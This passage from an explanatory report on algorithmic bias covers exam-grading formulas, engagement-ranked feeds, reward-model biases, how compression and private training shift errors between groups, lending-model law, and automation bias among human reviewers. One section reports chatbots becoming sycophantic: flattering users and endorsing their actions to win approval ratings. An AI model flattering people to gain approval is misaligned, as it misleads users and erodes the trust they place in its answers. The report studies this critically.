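Suppose that one student in 20 at a school usually fails mathematics, and that this year's class of 20 is about as strong as earlier ones. The formula would fail one of them, even if the teacher expected everybody to pass. It could also deny an A* to an exceptional student at a school where nobody had got one before. The formula could reproduce the national distribution of grades and still be wrong about both students, because their own work affected their grades only through their place in the ranking.

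Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are an unreliable guide. It relied on teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and gave those grades some weight in classes of up to about 15. Teachers' grades tended to be generous, so this benefited students in small classes, which are more common in private schools. Suppose using teachers' grades raises the share of top grades in very small classes by 12 percentage points. If these classes account for 20 percent of entries at private schools and 2 percent at large colleges, the overall share rises by 2.4 points at the private schools and 0.24 points at the colleges.

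The real difference was larger. Ofqual's interim report of August 2020 shows that the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes may not explain all of the gap. Across England, the formula lowered 39 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted.

Ofqual replied that the gaps between richer and poorer students were similar to those in earlier years, as one would expect from a formula meant to reproduce earlier results. Ofqual's reply doesn't address the complaint of a strong student who lost a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly.

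The government dropped the formula four days after students received their A-level results, and let them keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. This alternative meant many more top grades and more students with a claim to a university place. Teachers' grades can also reflect prejudice. Still, Ofqual could have checked unusual cases before publishing the results, or set up a quick appeal based on a student's own work. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a system.

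### Feeds ranked by engagement

Most social networks choose the order of posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In simplified form, a post's score is

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …,

where P is the predicted probability of each action and the weights *w* are set by the company. The aim is to keep people active on the site, which brings in advertising money. A post that insults a political opponent can score well because supporters share it and opponents reply.

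In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed about 800 Twitter users posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest posts, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users said the algorithm's political choices made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the latest ones.

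The researchers also re-ranked the posts by whether each user said they wanted to see them. This feed contained less anger and less hostility towards opponents. But it may also have shown users fewer posts from their opponents, who wrote many of the posts that users said they didn't want. Ranking posts by what users say they want may therefore reduce the abuse of a group without helping its members reach more people.

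Optimizing for engagement can also disadvantage ethnic and religious groups. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked friends' posts in the news feed, where people react quickly. The other suggested new friends, which people choose more carefully. The news feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions. They argue that people's quick reactions are more prejudiced than their considered choices, so an algorithm that learns from quick clicks overstates how prejudiced its users want to be.

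Even if the records of those clicks are accurate, clicks are a poor proxy for what people want, much as cost was for illness. If the company's aim is only to keep people clicking, clicks are the right target for that aim, but using them is still bad for everyone whose posts disappear.

A platform can change its weights without losing user activity. Facebook once counted an "angry" reaction as five likes, then cut its weight to zero in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from internal documents, that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were no less active. But this was one weight on one platform, so it doesn't show how much activity or revenue a platform would lose by switching fully to users' stated wishes. Milli and colleagues ran their comparison outside Twitter's own system, so they couldn't measure lost revenue either.

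### Chatbots trained to win approval

It is hard to write down a formula for a good answer. Developers of chatbots therefore often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, so the reward model becomes its objective.

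This second step can enlarge a small preference. Suppose that two answers are equally helpful, but one is in standard American English and the other in African American English. Suppose also that people choose the standard version 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. When developers train the chatbot, they usually add a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, full optimisation gives

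new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ÷ *β*).

If the chatbot originally produced the two versions equally often and *β* is 1, it will produce the standard version 60 percent of the time. If *β* is 0.1, it will do so more than 98 percent of the time. Real training usually stops before this optimum, but it shifts the chatbot's output in the same direction.

The ratings and the objective are both partly at fault here. If the 60 percent reflects prejudice about dialect, the ratings are flawed, and better instructions or a different group of raters might help. But perhaps 60 percent of people simply prefer one style and 40 percent prefer the other. In that case, the ratings accurately record a disagreement, and the objective makes the chatbot almost never use the style that a large minority prefers. Collecting more ratings from the same population would only make the 60 percent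 figure more precise.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for dialect bias using paired texts in African American Language and mainstream white English. The models' scores agreed with human preferences about 4 percent less often on the African American Language texts, and the models frequently scored those texts lower than the matching mainstream ones. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. Some users may prefer that, because they don't want a machine to imitate how they speak. The lower accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the models are worse at recognising which answer people would prefer when the texts are in African American Language.

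Reward models can also score the names of groups differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten public reward models to score every possible single-token answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. They found biases concerning identity groups, which they suggest may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content. If a group's name often appears in abusive text that raters reject, a reward model may learn to give the name itself a low score.

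Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a general language model, and some differences between reward models come from that starting model rather than from the ratings or the formula. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to warmth and relationships. The difference remained when both learned from identical ratings in the same way. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias in a reward model came from the raters.

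Users' ratings can be sincere and still make a bad objective, because people may prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers as better. Flattery becomes a bias between groups only if a chatbot agrees more readily with some groups than with others.

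Where raters disagree, developers can change how they combine the ratings. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences. It then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In their tests, this improved results for minority groups by more than 33 percent without worsening results for the majority. The method needs enough ratings to identify the groups, and it can't help people who weren't asked for ratings.

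## Can engineering choices make a model biased when data and target stay the same?

Two teams with the same records and target still have to decide how much each error counts, what kind of formula to fit, which inputs it may use, how far to shrink the model and where to put the threshold. Each of these choices can move errors from one group of people to another.

### Why average error favours the majority

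Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If 90 percent of the examples come from group A and 10 percent from group B, then

average error = 0.9 × error in A + 0.1 × error in B.

Suppose a change to the model would lower the error rate in A by one percentage point and raise it in B by eight. The fall in A takes 0.9 points off the overall average and the rise in B adds 0.8, so training will favour the change, as it would for any rise in B below nine points. A developer who gave the two groups equal weight would reject the change, because the average of the two error rates would rise by 3.5 points.

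The groups' interests conflict only if the model can't suit both at once. Aggregation bias, where the same facts mean different things for different groups, is one such case. Suppose an employer's test is in the first language of group A but not of group B. A score of *x* goes with *x* sales a week in A and 2*x* in B, and the model must use a single multiplier for everyone. If scores are spread the same way in both groups, squared error is smallest at

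0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

The model overestimates A's sales by 10 percent and underestimates B's by 45 percent. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would still give a multiplier of 1.1, and equal numbers from each group would give 1.5, which is wrong for both groups. A separate multiplier for each group would solve the problem, but the model would need to know each applicant's group.

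### One threshold, two sets of error rates

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 200 in each group will default. People in group A have long credit histories, so the model can separate those who will default from those who will repay fairly well. It gives 200 of them a 60 percent risk of default and the other 800 a 10 percent risk. People in group B have short histories, and the model gives 500 of them a 30 percent risk and the other 500 a 10 percent risk. On average, each predicted risk matches the actual default rate. The bank refuses everyone above its risk threshold.

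| Threshold | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Defaulters accepted in A | Defaulters accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 44% | 40% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Raising the threshold changes which group has more good borrowers refused. Longer credit histories would help group B, but the threshold alone causes this change, because it is the only difference between the two rows of the table.

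Error rates can differ just as widely in a real model. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It missed 63 percent of blond men but only 19 percent of blond women. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training pictures and blond women 14 percent. A lower threshold would have identified more of the blond men but also produced more false positives, which were already more common among women.

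### Shrinking a model

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. *Pruning* deletes some of a model's adjustable numbers, called weights, and *quantisation* stores the weights less precisely. Developers usually judge the compressed model by its overall accuracy.

When Hooker and colleagues pruned 95 percent of the weights in their hair-colour model, accuracy fell only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. But in relative terms, the false positive rate rose by 50 percent among men, from 0.93 to about 1.4 percent, and by 6 percent among women. The increase among men was mainly in older men, whose false positive rate doubled.

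The researchers concluded that compression preserves overall performance by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases. Their figures for blond people the model missed fit this conclusion less well. The share of blond women missed rose by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for blond men, although blond women were much more common in the data. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes.

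A later speech recognition experiment gives clearer evidence that an average can hide harm. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed two of the 32 layers from the part of a system that processes sound, then retrained the part that connects it to a language model. The share of words the system got wrong fell from 21.6 to 21.1 percent overall, but rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent for Black speakers. No other group's error rate rose significantly. Removing eight layers widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Further training helped every group, but proportionally it helped Asian speakers more than Black speakers. On other recordings, in English, Danish and Dutch, gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

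Compressed language models show a less regular pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions. Up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change. Answers the original model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others, with no general tendency. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, also found changes that offset each other. In one compressed model, the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 percentage points for men and fell by about 4 for women, which left the overall score almost unchanged.

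Severe compression may also push models towards stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 questions about people from different groups. The questions never gave enough information to answer them, so the right answer was always "unknown". They asked each question five times and selected those that the original model had never answered with a stereotype. With weights stored in 3 bits instead of 16, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 6 and 21 percent of these questions. At 4 bits the figure was 2 to 6 percent. At 8 bits it was below 1 percent, which suggests that chance variation between runs explains little of the effect.

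Mild compression therefore seems fairly safe on this test, and careful methods can help. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that image models can lose up to 90 percent of their weights without becoming more biased, if developers choose the pruning method well and train the model further. The language models in these three studies had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. Developers also can't tell from overall accuracy which groups a compressed model has harmed.

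### Training that protects privacy

Differential privacy protects individuals' records by limiting how much any one of them can affect the model. In ordinary training, each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce the error on that example. The private version caps the strength of each pull at a limit *S*,

capped pull = pull × min(1, *S* ÷ strength of pull),

and then adds random noise to the total.

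Examples that the model handles badly have the strongest pull, so the cap reduces their pull the most. If *S* is 1, a pull of strength 11 keeps 9 percent of its strength, and a pull of 110 keeps less than 1 percent. A rare group also has few examples, so the noise can drown out their combined pull.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits. They kept only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the 2s, while one trained with differential privacy recognised 77 and 98 percent. With only the cap or only the noise, the model recognised 93 percent of the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two. Longer training did not close the gap. The researchers also found that differential privacy reduced accuracy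 more for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training pictures, and for tweets in African American English.

These models may have done badly partly because of unsuitable training settings. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and others suggested that developers can avoid the disparity by tuning the settings for private training. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this more widely and found that tuning could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparity. Tuning also uses up some of the privacy protection.

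### Is it only that rare groups are rare?

One could argue that the underlying cause is still the data. The private model failed on 8s because the researchers had removed most of them, and the hair-colour model was trained on few blond men. If the groups had been equally common, the engineering choices might have done no harm.

This is largely right for the digits, since a complete record would have contained the missing 8s and restoring them would have been a good remedy. But as Suresh and Guttag point out, even a perfectly representative sample can serve a minority badly. More records of everyone would not change the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the average error. Even for the digits, both models learned from the same 500 examples, so scarcity alone can't explain why one recognised 97 percent of the 8s and the other 77 percent.

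The reply fails when the harmed group isn't rare. Demelius and colleagues cite research in which private training disproportionately harmed groups that were over-represented in the data, because their examples were more complex and so pulled harder on the model. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes the disparity to imbalance in the data, the cap on each example's pull, and differences in how strongly each group's distinguishing features show up, and only the first of these concerns rarity. The groups in the bank example were also the same size and equally likely to default.

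Compression can also reduce accuracy proportionally more on common things than on rare ones. When Wu and colleagues tested factual knowledge, compressed models usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones. This is only indirect evidence about bias, because the test covered facts rather than groups of people, and the models got few of the obscure facts right even before compression.

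### Many models, equally accurate

Several models can predict about equally well and still treat individuals and groups differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, half of each group would repay, and two models are each 90 percent accurate. The first wrongly approves 50 men and wrongly refuses 50 women, so it approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. The second makes 25 mistakes of each kind in each group, so it approves half of the men and half of the women.

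Developers routinely come across models with similar accuracy but different disparities, because a different random starting point or a slightly different set of inputs can produce them. A team that looks only at accuracy will choose among these models without knowing how their disparities differ.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that American lenders, employers and housing providers should have to search for less discriminatory models. Under the law as they describe it, a person who challenges a practice first shows that it disadvantages a protected group. The company can then justify the practice as necessary to its business. Even if the company succeeds, the challenger can win by producing an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. Black and colleagues would require the company to show, as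 part of its justification, that it had made a reasonable search for such an alternative. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if an equally accurate and less discriminatory one was easy to find. The company also has the data and already compares many models, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means to build a model.

Their main example is Upstart, the online lender. In 2020 it agreed to let outside investigators examine its model, and they found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different inputs and training settings, the investigators found models with less disparity whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt their approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The search took nearly two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the search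 ended.

### Objections to a duty to search

The most obvious objection is that searching for a less discriminatory model takes too much work. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, but that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked. Real companies have less information, but adding a measure of disparity to the tests they already run takes little extra work.

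Fairness does not always require a less accurate model, though a company might also claim that it does. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve more men. If both kinds of error rate count equally, the most accurate way to equalise approvals is to approve 100 women who will default. The bank then approves all the good borrowers and 9 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 91 percentage points. Laufer and colleagues prove that if a model's own difference is 91 points or less, some rule with equal approval rates does at least as well. Few real models are accurate enough to fall outside this result. However, it shows only that such a rule exists, and the company may not have informative enough inputs to find it.

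Chance is a more serious problem. If a team trains 100 models and keeps the one with the least disparity, part of that model's advantage will be luck and may disappear with new applicants. Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets and checked the chosen models on people whose data had not been used to choose them. On an income dataset, the gap in selection rates shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and the search method. By their measure, one type of model also became more useful and another became less useful. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already small, they found no significant reduction.

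A challenger can exploit chance too. Someone with the records could propose a rule that approves every past applicant who repaid, no past applicant who didn't, and every recent applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future.

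The law also limits how developers may use group data. Separate multipliers or thresholds for each group could themselves count as discrimination. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that Upstart's investigators ruled out the standard fairness techniques from the start, apparently for this reason. The investigators used race only to compare finished models, none of which took it as an input. Some people think that even this conflicts with the Supreme Court's decision against affirmative action in college admissions. Black and colleagues answer that the case concerned the use of race in decisions about individual applicants, and that choosing between models involves no such decision. A court could read the case differently.

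## Why do people accept an AI's output when it is wrong?

Organisations often have a person, such as a loan officer or a doctor, review an AI system's output to catch mistakes the developers didn't fix. That person may still miss them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by refusing a loan to a person the software wrongly flagged. In an *error of omission*, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a nurse sends home a patient whose heart attack a triage tool failed to detect.

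Psychologists use "bias" here to mean a fault in human judgement, which may affect all groups equally. It still contributes to bias between groups when the system makes mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Suppose software gives wrong advice about 20 percent of the people in one group and 5 percent in another, and reviewers accept 80 percent of the wrong advice in both. Review lowers the error rates to 16 and 4 percent, but errors still affect the first group four times as often.

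### Why people stop checking

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka argued that people treat an automated aid as a shortcut and stop looking for information that might contradict it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and attributed the bias mainly to attention. A pilot with several tasks tends to neglect the one that the automation seems to be handling. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify.

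Another explanation is that checking takes effort. Suppose a system is wrong once in 100 cases, and a five-minute check reveals half of its errors. A reviewer then has to make 200 checks on average, which take more than 16 hours, to catch one mistake. Someone whom the mistake would have harmed may think the checks are worth the time, but a reviewer with a queue of cases may not. As the system becomes more accurate, each check is less likely to find a mistake.

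People may also accept an output because its source seems competent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that chatbots make this worse, because their fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly. Finally, people may feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration of a trial with doctors, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes.

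These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching people at work, because a busy reviewer, a trusting one and one who feels no responsibility all click "accept". Experiments, however, can vary one condition at a time.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people across three experiments. Participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

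The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 46 percent of the questions right. Those with access got 71 percent right when the chatbot was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

The 80 percent figure overstates how much people deferred, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer on their own. A better estimate starts from the 14.3-percentage-point fall in accuracy. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8 percent of the questions it got wrong. If access made no difference when people didn't consult it, wrong advice led them to miss a question they would otherwise have got right in about 27 percent of those consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

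People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 percent on average compared with 65 percent for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. When participants in the third experiment rated each answer separately, they were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 percent), so lack of time doesn't seem to explain much of the deference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among other participants. They also followed its correct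 answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

### Effort, pay and attitudes

These participants got both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested money without that kind of feedback. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no consistent effect. This is only weak evidence that feedback caused most of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, because the bonus was small and few people could expect to win it.

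Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort a correction took. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure missed more of the real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An organisation that measured only accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were letting more of the AI's errors through.

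Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so distrust was bound to improve accuracy. If the system had been wrong one time in 20, sceptics might have introduced more errors by changing correct figures than they removed by correcting wrong ones.

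People sometimes appear to defer to an AI when they have just not noticed its error. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as confused digits, but only 31 percent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Even a reviewer who did not trust the AI at all could have missed the second kind.

### Doctors and other experts

Specialists can also accept wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

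| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy may not be as large in hospitals, where a product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use.

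Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with the flawed recommendations scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those with error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course made them less vulnerable.

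Rosbach and colleagues measured how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing incorrect advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

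There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

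Nearly all of these experiments concern errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to study because the researcher has to give people a chance to notice something the system failed to flag. But they may matter just as much for bias, for example when a tool misses more sick patients in one group than in another.

### Is the problem the AI or the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, object that the trial in Pakistan shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A misleading note from a colleague might have done the same damage. The trial didn't test this, because no group received the same errors from a human.

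The study also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the help the other doctors got from correct ones. The same is true of the radiologists, who probably scored higher with correct suggestions (80 percent) than they would have alone. Rodman and Zwaan argue in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* that the useful test is whether a doctor with AI does better than a doctor reasoning alone.

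What an experiment can show depends on the comparison its designers chose.

| Comparison | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI advice and wrong AI advice | How much it matters whether the advice is right | Dratsch and colleagues; Qazi and colleagues |
| No advice and wrong AI advice | Whether the advice makes people worse than they would be alone | Shaw and Nave; Rosbach and colleagues |
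| The same wrong advice, labelled as human or AI | Whether people defer more because the source is an AI | Goulas and colleagues; Kahn and colleagues |

Only the comparison of labels can answer Zwaan and colleagues. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made this comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers, telling some that a colleague had scored a student's exercise and others that an AI had. Each teacher saw the student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw one, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave their own score.

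When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague were 1.39 points away from the fair score on average. The AI label increased that distance by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval roughly 8 to 36 percent), and by about 14 percent without adjustment. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, although a test on all the teachers together found that the two cases differed.

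This is evidence that an AI label can increase deference, even when the right answer is easy to work out. But it also partly supports the objection, because if the AI label adds 0.30 to a gap of 1.39, more than four fifths of the remaining error would have been there with a human label too. Some of it might have been there even with no suggested score, which the experiment did not test.

The explanation for the effect is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was more able than a human grader, but also report that teachers rated the human as more able, for both harsh and lenient scores. The teachers gave these ratings after doing their own grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

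Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the evidence in saying that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. The paper it describes found a clear effect only in those groups, but warns that some of the differences between groups are uncertain.

An experiment on identifying aircraft found that people changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The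 public changed their answers in 12.1 percent of cases with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither group's difference was statistically significant.

Wrong information therefore seems to cause most of the harm, and the AI label sometimes adds to it. This matters when an organisation chooses a remedy, because warning staff about AI won't help much if they would have believed a colleague just as readily. An AI can also give the same wrong advice to thousands of reviewers, whereas human colleagues usually make different mistakes.

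### When people reject good advice

The opposite problem is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

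Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial in which some American doctors could use a chatbot and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 percent for doctors with the chatbot and 74 percent for those without, which is not a significant difference. The chatbot working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the chatbot may have distrusted its advice or asked it the wrong questions.

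Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong AI advice and how often they rejected correct advice. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 18 and 8 percent. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion to AI advice the bigger problem.

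That 45 percent is probably too high. The public's percentages are based on 1,592 trials, about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (702 people with five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with advice, gives about 1,560). So the total seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the advice. These people had nothing to change, but the analysis would have counted them as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

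They suggest that the cadets' training, which includes AI, made them better at judging when to rely on it. The cadets did respond to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested. But they were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice questions right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too. For example, the public came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier.

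Whether people trust a system too much or too little depends partly on what they have seen it do. Beck and colleagues cite research that found people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall. Over-reliance is more common when people see a system's strengths before its weaknesses. However, participants in Beck and colleagues' own study behaved much the same whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that doctors also find it hard to learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions. People may need to know that a suggestion was wrong before it changes their opinion of the system.

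Confidence in one's own ability also matters. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. People's stated views of AI are a poorer guide to whether they will defer to it. On a scale from −5 to 5, the Greek teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade students at −1.03 on average, and many worried that it would ignore a student's circumstances. Yet they were more likely to leave an unfairly harsh score in place if they thought an AI had given it.

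The same person can reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, so aversion and over-reliance are not simply opposite ends of a scale. A more useful measure is the difference between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. This difference was 13 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and about 34 points among participants in the third who got payment and feedback. Making everyone more suspicious could lower both rates without widening the difference.

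### When accepting the output makes sense

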